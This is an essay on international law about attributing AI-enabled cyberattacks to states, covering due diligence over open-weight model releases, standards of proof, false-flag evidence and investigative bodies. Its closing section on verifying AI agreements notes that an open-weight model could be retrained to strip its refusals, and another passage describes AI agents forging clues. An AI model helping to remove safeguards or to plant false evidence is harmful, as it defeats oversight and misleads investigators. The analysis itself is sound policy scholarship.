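Suppose a company in A publishes an open-weight model that is unusually good at breaking into industrial control systems. Criminals in another country then use it to black out B's capital. A did not help the criminals, and they are not on its territory. B might still argue that A should have stopped the company from releasing the model.

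B's best argument is that A's duty must begin before the release. Due diligence applies when a state has power over the source of a danger and is aware of the risk. A has that power only before the release, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. If the duty began only when someone committed an attack, A could no longer prevent misuse of the model. Similarly, a government has to inspect a hazardous factory near a border before it explodes.

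A would also find it hard to claim ignorance. In The Wire China, Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper write that American and Chinese authorities both examine open-weight models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested models including DeepSeek's for unsafe behaviour. In China, a think tank linked to the government evaluated 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks, and the internet regulator has urged developers to assess security flaws more thoroughly. If A's testers had found that the model could shut down a substation, and A had still let the company publish it, B could say that A knowingly accepted the danger.

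A's arguments fit existing law better. The experts' norm and the Corfu Channel judgment concern harmful acts that use a state's territory. Putting a file online does not harm B's rights, and the criminals attacked from elsewhere. A knew that someone might misuse the model but did not know of any particular attack, whereas Albania knew there were mines in a strait that ships were using. The 2001 articles on hazardous activities require states to prevent harm, but only harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences, such as pollution. B would have to stretch them to cover software that strangers later chose to use in a crime.

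State practice supports the same conclusion. Governments have long allowed people to publish tools that security testers and criminals both use, and other states have not treated this as a breach of international law. The United States and China both promote open models in their industrial policy. Loke and Casper write that Chinese companies produced 41 per cent of the models downloaded from Hugging Face, so China would have a strong reason to reject a rule that made governments responsible for releases. American developers also publish open models. Defenders use open models to find weaknesses before attackers do.

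B would also have trouble proving causation. If the criminals could have downloaded an equally capable model from another country, A could argue that the blackout would have happened anyway. This argument is weaker if the model was the first to make such attacks possible.

For now, A is unlikely to breach international law merely by failing to block a release. The duty of due diligence would be much easier to apply to a user A knew about. Other cases fall in between. The table assumes that this duty is binding on A.

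| What A did | Would A be in breach? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Let a company publish a model without any sign of unusual danger | No | A did not know of a specific risk |
| Let it publish a model after A's own testers found that it could black out a city | Unsettled, but B's strongest case against a release | A knew the risk and could still prevent it |
| Left a version retrained for attacks on power grids online in A after B reported it | Arguable | A could remove the file, though copies would remain elsewhere |
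| Ignored B's evidence that a person in A was using a model to attack B's grid | Yes, if A could have stopped the person | A knew of the attack and had power over the attacker |
| Gave such a version to the militia for use against B | Probably, even without due diligence | A supported the attack itself |

If only actual knowledge counts, governments have an incentive not to test models, because careful testing exposes them to more legal risk than never looking. A standard based on what a state ought to have known would remove much of that incentive, but it would require some agreement on what a competent government should test for. Without that agreement, B would judge A's precautions after a blackout, when the danger seems obvious, while A would recall making its decision when several similar models were already available.

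## How much proof an accusation needs

Whether B accuses A of ordering the attack or of ignoring the gang, A will dispute the facts. Who wins then depends on the burden and the standard of proof. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence falls short, and the standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to establish a fact. In an international court, a state that asserts a fact has to prove it, so B would have to prove its accusation.

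Lawyers disagree about whether the burden of proof exists outside court. In Chen and colleagues' study, the Chinese team members think that an accuser bears it in any dispute between two states. The European members think that, strictly speaking, the concept belongs only in proceedings before a court or another third party, although they also expect an accuser to support its claims.

### Four standards

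International law has no single standard of proof. The four standards below are ordered from weakest to strongest. Judges rarely attach numbers to them, so the percentages are only illustrations.

| Standard | What the evidence must show | Rough probability | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable grounds | A sensible person could believe the charge | Sometimes below 50% | UN fact-finding missions |
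| Balance of probabilities | The charge is more likely true than not | Over 50% | Ordinary civil cases in English-speaking countries |
| Clear and convincing evidence | The charge is highly probable | About 75% | Some serious civil claims in the United States |
| Fully conclusive evidence | No reasonable doubt remains | 95% or more | The gravest charges before the International Court of Justice (ICJ) |

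Fact-finding missions, including the international investigators of chemical attacks in Syria, can use "reasonable grounds" as their standard of proof because their findings do not punish anyone directly. The ICJ has used many other phrases to describe the proof it requires, but *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) suggests reading them as different wordings of three familiar standards.

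The highest standard of proof decided much of Bosnia's case against Serbia. Bosnia argued for the balance of probabilities, because the case concerned a broken treaty and was not a criminal trial. Serbia wanted proof that left no room for reasonable doubt. The ICJ (2007) held that charges of exceptional gravity need evidence that is "fully conclusive", and applied this standard to both the genocide and Serbia's responsibility for it. *Revisiting the Standard of Proof for Charges of Exceptional Gravity* (2023) finds that the judges allowed little flexibility, even though evidence of an intent to destroy a group is hard to obtain.

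For the lesser charge that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide, the judges required a high level of certainty appropriate to its seriousness, and Bosnia won on that point. B might also find it easier to prove that A neglected its duty to stop the gang than that A ordered the attack. The ICJ has not defined exceptional gravity, but a charge that a government deliberately cut power to a city's hospitals could well qualify.

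### A night test in the Corfu Channel

One of Britain's two main charges against Albania was that two Yugoslav warships, with Albania's connivance, had laid the mines that two British destroyers struck in 1946. Lieutenant-Commander Kovacic, a former Yugoslav officer, testified that he had seen mines loaded onto the ships shortly before the explosions. The ICJ found this evidence insufficient in *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), because such a serious charge required a degree of certainty that Britain had not reached.

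The second charge was that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever laid them. A victim often cannot get direct proof of what happens inside territory that another state exclusively controls, so on this charge the judges allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence".

A good deal of indirect evidence suggested that Albania knew about the mines in the Corfu Channel. Albania watched the strait closely and had fired towards British cruisers there in May 1946. The nearest mine was about 500 metres from the coast, and experts estimated that the minelayers had needed at least two hours. In January 1949 the experts sent a blacked-out motor ship past a look-out point at the site on a moonless night, and observers on shore both saw and heard it. Albania had also protested to the UN about the British minesweepers without complaining about the mines.

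The judges in the Corfu Channel case still required inferences to leave no room for reasonable doubt. They also said that Albania's control of its waters did not shift the burden of proof. But an editorial comment, *Corfu Channel Case*, concluded that the greater freedom to use indirect evidence had shifted the burden in practice.

B could use the same approach to show that A knew about the gang, for example by asking experts whether A's network monitoring would have detected the attack. It would help less in proving that A ordered the attack, because nobody can re-enact a private conversation between an official and a contractor. B would also have a weaker argument for inferring what A knew if the agents ran on servers in a third country, because that country had exclusive control of the machines.

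### Mines with Iranian serial numbers

During the Iran–Iraq War, the US Navy attacked Iranian oil platforms in October 1987 and April 1988. The United States said it was defending itself after a missile hit the tanker *Sea Isle City* and a mine damaged the warship *Samuel B. Roberts*. In the Oil Platforms case, the ICJ (2003) held that the United States had to prove Iran was responsible for both the missile and the mine, and found its evidence insufficient.

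The evidence about the missile was poor. The Americans had no fragments of it, and the judges thought the American satellite pictures of the alleged launch sites were unclear. A Kuwaiti officer had seen a missile pass overhead, but he made his statement ten years later, and the Arabic version did not give the missile's direction. Shipping publications had blamed Iran, but the judges could not tell where the publications got their information, and warned that many reports may come from a single source.

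Iran suggested that Iraq had fired the missile. The judges said they did not have to decide which country was more likely to have fired it. Suppose they had put the chances at 45 per cent for Iran, 35 per cent for Iraq and 20 per cent for someone else. Iran would have been the leading suspect, but the United States would still have failed to prove its case.

The evidence about the mine was stronger. Minesweepers had found other mines nearby with serial numbers matching those of Iranian mines, including some seized from an Iranian ship. But both sides in the war were laying mines, and the judges called the evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". B might be in a similar position if it found a privately modified AI model on an attack server and an identical copy on a computer belonging to A's contractor. The match would link the contractor to the model, but someone else might have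 used another copy in the attack.

Besides finding the Americans' proof insufficient, the judges found that attacking the platforms had not been necessary for self-defence. Iran's claim for compensation failed on other grounds. The judgment never specified the standard of proof, and one of the judges, Rosalyn Higgins, criticised this omission in a separate opinion.

### Responding without a court

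Most accusations of hacking never reach a court, so the victim decides whether it has enough evidence. According to Chen and colleagues, the prevailing view is that a more severe response should rest on stronger evidence. Governments' published positions are vague about how strong it must be. The Czech Republic refers to "a sufficient degree of certainty", and Estonia asks for reasonable rather than absolute certainty.

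The existing rules do not fit this sliding scale well. According to the CCDCOE, most of the *Tallinn Manual*'s experts think that a state that takes countermeasures against the wrong country commits a wrongful act itself. Yet a state that uses force in self-defence, which is far more dangerous, may be excused for a reasonable mistake. ComplexDiscovery's *Who Did It?* summarises Jeremy Davis's proposal to correct this by requiring proof on the balance of probabilities for countermeasures and clear and convincing evidence for self-defence. The drawback is that B could then suspend its obligations to A on evidence that A is only slightly more likely than not to be responsible, which would harm A if it were innocent.

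The Chinese and European scholars also disagree about evidence that a state obtains illegally, for instance by hacking into a suspected contractor. In the Corfu Channel case, the judges condemned Britain's unauthorised minesweeping but relied on the evidence it produced. The Chinese team thinks a government should not base a public accusation on illegally obtained evidence. The European team thinks it may, provided the accusation is correct and the government answers separately for how it got the evidence.

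### What "high confidence" means

Intelligence agencies use terms that are easily mistaken for standards of proof. Some express probability. On British agencies' scale, "highly likely" means roughly 80 to 90 per cent and "likely" roughly 55 to 75 per cent. Britain used both terms in 2023 when assessing the Conti gang's links with Russian intelligence.

American agencies rate their *confidence* in a judgement as high, moderate or low based on the quality of the sources and reasoning behind it, separately from how likely they think it is to be true. In January 2025, the CIA said with low confidence that Covid-19 was more likely to have a research-related origin than a natural one. Security companies use the same words without a common scale, so Anthropic's "high confidence" in its 2025 attribution to China may not mean what it would at the CIA.

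A government cannot tell from any of these terms whether it has enough evidence to act, and the accused has not had a chance to challenge that evidence. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies had high confidence that Iraq was continuing its chemical and biological weapons programmes, but inspectors who searched the country after the invasion found no stockpiles.

### A rule for deciding when to act

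One way to choose a standard is to compare the harm that each of two mistakes would do. Suppose B must either act against A or do nothing.

1. Let C1 be the cost of acting against A if it is innocent, and C2 the cost of letting A go if it is guilty.
2. Let P be the probability that A is guilty.
3. Acting is a mistake only if A is innocent, so its expected cost is (1 − P) × C1.
4. Doing nothing is a mistake only if A is guilty, so its expected cost is P × C2.
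5. Acting has the lower expected cost if P is greater than C1 / (C1 + C2).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, B should act when P is above 50 per cent, which is the balance of probabilities. If acting against an innocent state is nine times as bad as failing to act against a guilty one, P must be above 90 per cent. The English jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer implies a threshold of about 91 per cent.

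To estimate P, B starts with a prior, the probability it gives to A's guilt before looking at the evidence from the attack. It then asks how much more likely that evidence would be if A were guilty than if A were innocent. In an invented example, a prior of 20 per cent means the odds of guilt are 1 to 4.

Suppose B starts with odds of 1 to 4 that A ordered an attack. If the attackers used a hosted model, its provider's logs might contain evidence that would turn up in 50 of every 100 attacks that A ordered but in only one of every 100 that it did not. This evidence is 50 times likelier if A is guilty, so the odds become 50 to 4, a probability of about 93 per cent. If the attackers instead ran an open-weight model, B has only the weaker evidence that survives elsewhere. Suppose that evidence would turn up in 30 of every 100 attacks that A ordered and five of every 100 that it did not. It is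 six times likelier if A is guilty, so the odds become 6 to 4, or 60 per cent.

| Evidence | Probability that A is guilty | Request for an explanation (equal costs, needs over 50%) | Sanctions (C1 nine times C2, needs over 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior only | 20% | No | No |
| Open-weight model, thin evidence | 60% | Yes | No |
| Hosted model, provider's logs | 93% | Yes | Yes |

With the thin evidence, B can justify questioning A but not imposing sanctions. A private question might be justified with even less evidence. If asking an innocent A does only a ninth as much harm as failing to ask a guilty one, the threshold falls to 10 per cent, and the prior alone is enough to justify asking.

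The result depends on the prior. A government that distrusts A might start at 50 per cent, and the logs would raise that to 98. An ally of A that started at 5 per cent would reach only 72 and would still oppose sanctions. Both could be reasoning correctly from the same logs. B also has to avoid counting anything twice. If it set a high prior because A had a motive, it cannot also count that motive as new evidence.

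"Guilty" has to mean that A did the specific thing B accuses it of. If the logs make it 93 per cent likely that A's contractor carried out the attack, and there is a 70 per cent chance that the contractor, if it did, was acting on A's orders, the probability that A ordered the attack is only about 65 per cent.

### When clues are not independent

Several weak clues can add up to a strong case, but only if they are independent. Suppose B finds that the attackers worked during A's office hours, wrote notes in A's language and rented servers from a company popular in A. If the clues are independent and each is six times as likely if A is guilty as if it is not, together they multiply the odds of A's guilt by 216. If B had put the probability of A's guilt at 20 per cent before finding them, it should now put it at 98 per cent.

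That calculation is wrong if all three clues show only that the attackers live in A. A criminal gang in A would keep the same hours, write in the same language and probably use the same company. Once B knows where the attackers live, the second and third clues add almost nothing, and the probability stays near 60 per cent.

Expert opinions can overlap in the same way. If five security companies rely on the same leaked file, their findings are not independent. The same is true if two companies ask the same AI model to analyse it. Chen and colleagues expect AI tools to help investigators process large amounts of data, but say that investigators must still justify each step from the evidence to the conclusion.

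### Olympic Destroyer

Attackers can also plant clues. On 9 February 2018, malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. It took the Games' website offline, so that visitors could not print their tickets, and reporters at the ceremony lost their Wi-Fi. Researchers named it Olympic Destroyer and soon found evidence against groups linked to three countries. Talos, the research team of the American company Cisco, reviewed the clues:

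- *North Korea.* The malware erased large files by overwriting only their first 4,096 bytes, as the North Korean group Lazarus had done. It also looked for a file with a name similar to those in a Lazarus bank theft.
- *China.* It shared 18.5 per cent of its code with a password-stealing tool used by the Chinese group APT3. That tool was itself based on Mimikatz, a program that anyone can download. Another function had previously appeared only in malware from a second Chinese group, APT10.
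- *Russia.* It stole passwords and spread through networks much like NotPetya, the destructive malware that Western governments had blamed on Russian military intelligence.

The strongest clue was the Rich header, a hidden record that Microsoft's programming tools leave in a program, listing the components and versions used to build it. According to the Russian security company Kaspersky, quoted in Security Affairs, the header in Olympic Destroyer's file-erasing component was a "100% match" with known Lazarus malware and matched no other file in the company's collection.

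Kaspersky's researchers thought this was too good to be true. They explain on Securelist, the company's research site, that the header described a program built with Visual Studio 6, a Microsoft tool from the 1990s. But the malware referred to a Windows component that did not exist then, and contained start-up code from Visual Studio 2010. When they built similar code with the 2010 version, the header was completely different. Someone had copied the header from Lazarus's malware. The researchers also found another copy of the malware, apparently built in a hurry after the attack began, whose header looked genuine.

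In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of Russia's GRU over Olympic Destroyer, NotPetya and other attacks. Russia denied involvement.

The header shows why a perfect match can be weak evidence. Suppose a real Lazarus program would have this header half the time, and a program by anyone else would have it by accident once in 10,000 times. The match then seems 5,000 times likelier if Lazarus wrote the program, which raises a prior probability of 20 per cent that it did to over 99.9 per cent. But if there is a one-in-ten chance that another attacker would deliberately copy the header, the match is only about five times likelier, and the probability rises to only about 56 per cent. Making an accidental match even rarer would change this result very little, because the chance of forgery limits what any match can prove.

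The same limit applies to a provider's logs. For the logs to be 50 times more likely if A is guilty than if it is innocent, they must have less than a 2 per cent chance of appearing when A is innocent, whatever the cause. A third party could open an account in the name of A's contractor or steal the contractor's access key. If the chance of forgery is 10 per cent, even logs that A was certain to leave can raise the probability of its guilt to only about 71 per cent, well short of what B needs for sanctions.

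The hardest clues to plant are usually those a forger does not know about or cannot reach, such as an intercepted call or payments from a ministry's account. Talos points out that the organisations most likely to have such evidence may be the least willing to share it. A hacking group's published habits are easier to copy, especially for an AI agent that can read every report on a rival group and imitate its code. False clues also help a guilty government after the attack, because it can answer a correct accusation by citing researchers who blamed someone else in good faith.

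### Should the standard be lower or higher?

The best argument for a lower standard is that a high one rewards secrecy. If A always uses an open-weight model and deletes the prompts, B may never be more than 60 per cent sure that A was responsible. If sanctions require 90 per cent, A can attack repeatedly without being punished, and other states will learn to do the same. C2, the harm from letting A go, should therefore include the future attacks that B encourages by doing nothing. But with C1 at nine times the original C2, C2 would have to rise more than sixfold before a 60 per cent probability justified sanctions.

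B could instead wait for more evidence. If a second attack leaves clues as strong as the first set and independent of it, the probability that A is behind both attacks rises from 60 to 90 per cent. A third such set would raise it to about 98 per cent. Waiting could be harmful if each attack causes a blackout. The new clues would also mislead B if one gang carried out all the attacks, or if one forger kept planting the same clues.

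The risk that a third party will frame A is a reason to require more proof. A state that would benefit from a quarrel between A and B has little reason to forge evidence if nobody acts without near-certainty. A lower standard makes it easier for a forgery to succeed, so it could encourage more forgeries and make the evidence itself less reliable.

Escalation is another reason, because an innocent A would see sanctions as an unprovoked breach by B and might retaliate, which raises C1. In 100 cases with evidence as weak as in the open-weight example, A would be innocent in 40. If C1 is nine and C2 is one, imposing sanctions every time would do 360 units of harm, compared with 60 for never imposing them.

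Governments may also accuse rivals for political reasons. Even an honest government has a bias toward accusing, because much of the harm from a false accusation falls on the accused. Suppose that B bears only one of the nine units of C1 and A bears the other eight. If B considers only the harm to itself, its threshold for sanctions falls from 90 per cent to 50 per cent. Any standard that the United States and China agreed on would apply both to American charges about QTFY and to China's charge that the NSA attacked its National Time Service Center.

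Requiring accusers to publish evidence would make politically motivated charges harder to make. Eichensehr (2020) proposes that international law require public accusations to include enough evidence for others to cross-check them, and criticises the United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands for blocking the development of evidentiary standards. Chen and colleagues found no state that considers disclosure legally required, although Russia says governments should not publicly blame another state without supplying technical evidence. Hakmeh and colleagues note that a government often cannot publish its technical evidence without compromising intelligence sources. Future forgers could also learn from published evidence what investigators look for.

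A lower standard of proof is easiest to justify for mild responses, such as asking questions or requesting records, where a mistake does little harm. The risks of frame-ups and escalation matter most for sanctions and anything more severe. B can therefore question A on weak evidence without treating that evidence as proof, but it then has to decide how to interpret any refusal to answer.

### When the accused refuses to answer

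The Corfu Channel judges said that a state may have to explain an unlawful act on its territory, and cannot simply reply that it knows nothing. Some writers would go further and reverse the burden of proof, so that a state would have to show it was not responsible for an attack that came from its computers. That state usually has better access to the facts, but Chen and colleagues agree that existing law does not support this reversal. In 2015 the UN's group of government experts said that an attack's apparent origin in a state's territory may not be enough to attribute the attack to that state.

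Reversing the burden of proof would also let attackers choose which state had to defend itself. If an attacker rented a server in the United States, the US government would have to prove its innocence, and proving that no American agency was involved could mean opening every agency's files.

A more modest approach is to leave the burden of proof with the accuser but let judges draw an adverse inference, treating a refusal to produce evidence as a sign that the evidence would be damaging. International judges have been reluctant to do this. Bosnia asked for complete copies of minutes from Serbia's Supreme Defence Council, parts of which had been blacked out as military secrets. The judges did not order Serbia to produce them, and said only that they had noted Bosnia's suggestion that they might draw their own conclusions. The court's vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, dissented, arguing that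 the documents would probably have shed light on the central questions. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain withheld naval orders on grounds of secrecy, and the judges drew no adverse conclusion from that either.

The main objection is that innocent states keep secrets too. A's intelligence service may have used AI agents for spying unrelated to the power cut, and it would refuse to open its records whether or not it had attacked B. In late 2002, for example, the American government treated the gaps in Iraq's declaration to the UN as evidence of hidden weapons. Later investigators concluded that Saddam Hussein had been deliberately ambiguous, partly because he wanted Iran to believe he might still have them.

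How much a refusal proves therefore depends on how often an innocent state would refuse the same request. Suppose B thinks the accused state is 60 per cent likely to be guilty and asks for all of its intelligence service's records on AI. If 90 per cent of guilty states and 60 per cent of innocent ones would refuse, a refusal raises the probability of guilt only to 69 per cent. If B instead asks for a copy of one contractor's server, and 90 per cent of guilty states but only 10 per cent of innocent ones would refuse, a refusal raises it to 93 per cent, which is enough for sanctions.

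A guilty state can also satisfy a narrow request more easily, because it can wipe the server before handing it over. If half of guilty states would do this, a refusal raises the probability that A is guilty to only 88 per cent, and a clean server is weak evidence that A is innocent.

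## Who investigates and how evidence is shared

If B asks A for a contractor's server and then acts as the judge of A's answer, A has no reason to accept the verdict, and governments that trade with both countries may doubt it too. B could instead take its case to a standing international body, or join other states in an inquiry into that one attack. Who investigates affects what evidence they can get and who is likely to believe their findings.

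| Investigator | Who appoints it | What it can reach | Whose word it has to take |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accusing state | Its own government | Its own networks and intelligence, and whatever allies and companies share | Its own agencies'; outsiders then have to take the government's |
| A standing body, such as the chemical weapons team on Syria | An official whom the member states appoint | What members and witnesses supply; sites only if the host state opens them | Witnesses' and member states', including rivals of the accused |
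| A joint or expert inquiry, such as the one on flight MH17 | The states that set it up | Its members' evidence, and whatever the accused offers | Its members', some of which may have an interest in the result |

### Accusations by the victim

A victim has good evidence of what happened on its own networks but no lawful way to inspect the accused state's. It also has a stake in what the investigation finds. American and Chinese agencies have accused each other for years with both of these limitations.

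The best-known American case is against Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that Microsoft named and that the company and several governments exposed in May 2023. It used the network of hacked routers that American authorities disrupted in December 2023. In February 2024, American agencies said that the group worked for the Chinese state and had hidden in the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, in some cases for at least five years. They concluded that it was preparing to disrupt those services in a crisis, because its choice of targets did not fit ordinary spying. The hackers mostly used administrative software already on the victims' computers, so they left little malware for outsiders to examine. The agencies published detailed advice on finding the intruders, but not the intelligence that tied them to the Chinese state.

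China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center answered with three reports in 2024 that called Volt Typhoon an American fabrication. It first blamed a ransomware gang, citing research by security companies. Western analysts said it had misread that research. It later pointed to a CIA tool, known from a 2017 leak, that can insert foreign-language text into malware. The tool's existence does not show that anyone used it in this case.

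China has made accusations of its own. In April 2025, police in Harbin announced that they were seeking three alleged NSA employees over cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games, which the city had hosted in February. In October, the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of hacking the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's official time. According to the ministry, the NSA began in 2022 by exploiting a flaw in a foreign brand of phone used by the centre's staff, then entered the centre's computers with stolen passwords and eventually deployed 42 hacking tools. Chinese technicians published a description of the tools. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the accusation, and American officials responded by pointing to Chinese hacking.

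The Chinese charges are plausible, because documents Edward Snowden leaked describe the NSA doing similar things. But many of the agency's tools leaked online in 2016 and 2017, so similar code is now weaker evidence of NSA involvement. The American charges have had more outside support, since foreign governments and private companies have reported finding the same hackers. That support is only partly independent, because those governments share intelligence with the US government and many of the companies sell to it. A Chinese company would also risk much more by contradicting its government than an American company would. Governments without their own evidence will mostly believe the accuser they already trust.

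The two sides may be franker in private. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had linked the intrusions into American infrastructure to US support for Taiwan at a December 2024 meeting in Geneva. The remarks were indirect, but the Americans took them as an admission. In public, China continued to deny involvement.

### The chemical weapons investigators in Syria

During Syria's civil war, the UN Security Council set up a joint mechanism with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks. The mechanism blamed the Syrian government for some attacks and the Islamic State group (ISIL) for others. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed proposals to extend it in October and November 2017, and the mechanism closed.

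No state has a veto at the OPCW. In a statement published by the OPCW (2025), its director-general recalled that 65 member states, a third of the total, asked for a special session on the problem in spring 2018. In June the members voted 82 to 24 to instruct the secretariat to identify the perpetrators, according to Clingendael Spectator's *The OPCW and Chemical Weapons*. The director-general then created the Investigation and Identification Team.

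The team's mandate covered only attacks in Syria for which a separate fact-finding mission had already established that someone had used, or had probably used, chemical weapons (OPCW, 2019). It excluded attacks on which the joint mechanism had reached a conclusion about blame. The team belonged to the secretariat and answered to the director-general.

The OPCW team investigating chemical attacks in Syria used "reasonable grounds" as its standard of proof. The OPCW (2019) said that the team would work to a "predefined degree of certainty", so it could not lower the standard later to suit a weak case. Syria refused to admit the team's head, according to Dawn's *New chemical weapons team starts work to find Syria culprits*. The investigators therefore relied on evidence they could get elsewhere. Modern Diplomacy's *OPCW identifies ISIL as perpetrators of 2015 chemical attack in Syria* (2024)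 lists interviews, samples, computer modelling, satellite images, maps of the front line, authenticated videos and information from member states.

In its first report, in April 2020, the team blamed Syria's air force for three sarin and chlorine attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Investigation Confirms Syria Responsible for Three Chemical Attacks in 2017*. The team later blamed the air force for attacks on Saraqib and Douma in 2018. According to the OPCW (2023), it had reasonable grounds to believe that at least one helicopter of an elite unit had dropped two cylinders at Douma. In its fourth report, the team blamed ISIL for a 2015 attack.

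The team could reach these conclusions from a distance partly because there were few suspects. The rebels had no aircraft, so evidence that a helicopter had dropped a cylinder ruled out most suspects. Chemists could also compare sarin from an attack with samples from the stockpile that Syria had declared. B would have neither advantage after the power cut, because anyone can rent a server or download a public model.

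Russia and Syria objected to the team's authority and its methods. Russia argued that the convention gave the secretariat no power to assign blame, and that only the Security Council could do so. After losing the vote, Russia and its supporters tried to delay the team's work, according to Al-Bab's *Political pressures expected as new team starts investigating chemical attacks in Syria* (2019). Syria denied ever having used chemical weapons. Both governments called the OPCW politicised, and Russia complained that investigators had not visited the sites and relied on witnesses from rebel areas. Critics also cited an internal engineering assessment, leaked in 2019, which suggested that someone had placed the Douma cylinders by hand, a theory the team considered and rejected.

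The complaint about sources has some merit, because several states that supplied information wanted Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, to lose power. The complaint about remote work is weaker coming from Syria, which had kept the investigators out. A team that only wanted to blame Assad would also have had little reason to spend time on a case against ISIL.

The first report also began a process for holding a member accountable for a major breach. The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused* describes this process as unprecedented in the convention's 23 years. The finding on "reasonable grounds" led to a mild penalty in April 2021, when the members suspended Syria's right to vote.

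Much more evidence became available after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. Inspectors and the new authorities found a cache of undeclared chemical weapons, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026). Syria has since destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) reports that the OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July. The government has given the OPCW about 100,000 documents, according to *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program* (Jeles, 2026), published by Syria's state news agency.

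The cache shows that Assad's government lied about its stockpile. This makes the team's findings more credible, but it does not show who ordered the attack on Douma. The documents might show who did, although investigators will have to allow for the new government's interest in blaming the old one. Investigators received Syria's own records only after Assad's government had fallen.

Outside Syria, the OPCW has been more cautious. After the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal was poisoned in England in 2018, it confirmed which substance the attackers had used but did not identify them. Russia proposed a joint investigation with Britain, which had accused it of the attack. The OPCW's executive council rejected the proposal by 15 votes to 6, with 17 abstentions. Britain did not want to share its evidence with its main suspect. The United States and China would each have the same worry about sharing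 evidence with the other in a joint inquiry into an AI attack.

### The aviation council and flight MH17

A missile shot down flight MH17 in July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. According to UN News (2025), the Netherlands formed a joint investigation team with Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine. In 2018 the team traced the missile launcher to a Russian army unit. Russia distrusted the inquiry because Ukraine, its opponent in the conflict, was a member. Russia had also vetoed a proposed UN tribunal in 2015.

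In March 2022, Australia and the Netherlands took their case against Russia to the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), where Russia had no veto. Article 84 of the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, allows a state to bring the Council a dispute that negotiations have failed to settle. The Council consists of 36 governments, and parties to a dispute cannot vote on it. Russia stopped taking part in the case in June 2024, saying that ICAO had no jurisdiction, according to Meduza's *U.N. aviation authority rules Russia responsible for 2014 downing of Malaysia Airlines* (2025).

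On 12 May 2025, the ICAO Council voted that Russia had breached Article 3 bis, which requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. ICAO said this was the first time its Council had decided the merits of a dispute between members. ICAO's announcement gives no vote count, but the UK Government's *MH17* refers to "a clear majority". On 30 June the Council ordered the three countries to begin negotiating reparations, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Russia responsible for downing of Flight MH17*.

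The Council's member governments had to decide whether to believe evidence about the crash that others had collected. A finding by five countries' investigators so became a ruling by a UN agency, without Russia's cooperation. But diplomats who vote on instructions from their governments are easier to accuse of bias than judges are.

The practical effect has been small so far. The Moscow Times (2025) points out that ICAO has no regulatory power and relies on moral suasion. Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice in September 2025, and under the convention an appeal suspends the decision. In November 2026, foreign ministry spokesperson Maria Zakharova confirmed that the decision was frozen, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026). She said Russia had nine grounds of appeal and the case had reached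 the merits. The Ukrainian agency УНН's *Украина и партнеры дожали* (2026) reports that Russia did not stand for election to the Council later that month, after Ukraine, the United States and European countries had taken a joint position.

Russia's main argument is that the convention does not apply in armed conflict, because Article 89 preserves states' "freedom of action" in war. *Can an aggressor invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention* (Pezzano, 2026) argues that a state which starts a war by aggression cannot use this clause to escape its obligations. Pezzano concedes that the argument would be hard to apply here, because Russia's legal position in eastern Ukraine in 2014 is less clear than after the full-scale invasion. If an AI agreement had a similar clause, B might have nowhere to take its complaint about a wartime blackout.

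According to a summary by the American Society of International Law (ASIL), Russia also challenges the Council's standard of proof, its handling of evidence and its attribution of the attack to Russia. The judges may therefore have to decide how carefully a political body must weigh evidence before it holds a state responsible.

### Inspecting data centres

Research on verifying AI agreements has concentrated on checking that large data centres do only what their owners have declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers uses of thousands of AI chips over several months. Attribution is relatively easy at that scale because a data centre has an address and an owner, so inspectors who find an undeclared training run know whom to question.

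The attack on B's grid would use far too little computing for such a system to detect. An eight-chip server running for four days provides 32 chip-days of computing. Two thousand chips running for two months provide about 120,000, nearly 4,000 times as much.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify compliance. Three use equipment: security features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. None of these would help much with an undeclared rented server. The other three, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence, rely on people and could also be used in proxy cases.

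A whistleblower at A's contractor could supply the invoice or instruction that B lacks. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. They also note that a state can gather intelligence without anyone's permission, but third parties find the results hard to verify. Third parties have the same difficulty with the American case against Volt Typhoon.

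They also suggest that refusing to cooperate with verification could count either as a sign of a violation or as a violation of procedure. The second approach is fairer to an innocent state with secrets to protect, because B could object to A's refusal without claiming that it proved A had attacked the grid.

Private actors fit less easily into this research. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that governments play a major role in AI development and that well-resourced states are the likely violators. They think it would be difficult to monitor everything people do with a model, because inspectors would have to know about every copy. Their most promising suggestion is to keep a model's weights inside a secure, closely monitored data centre, but this is impossible once a developer has published the weights. They also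 suggest designing AI systems to refuse to violate international agreements, but A's contractor could retrain an open-weight model to remove that refusal.

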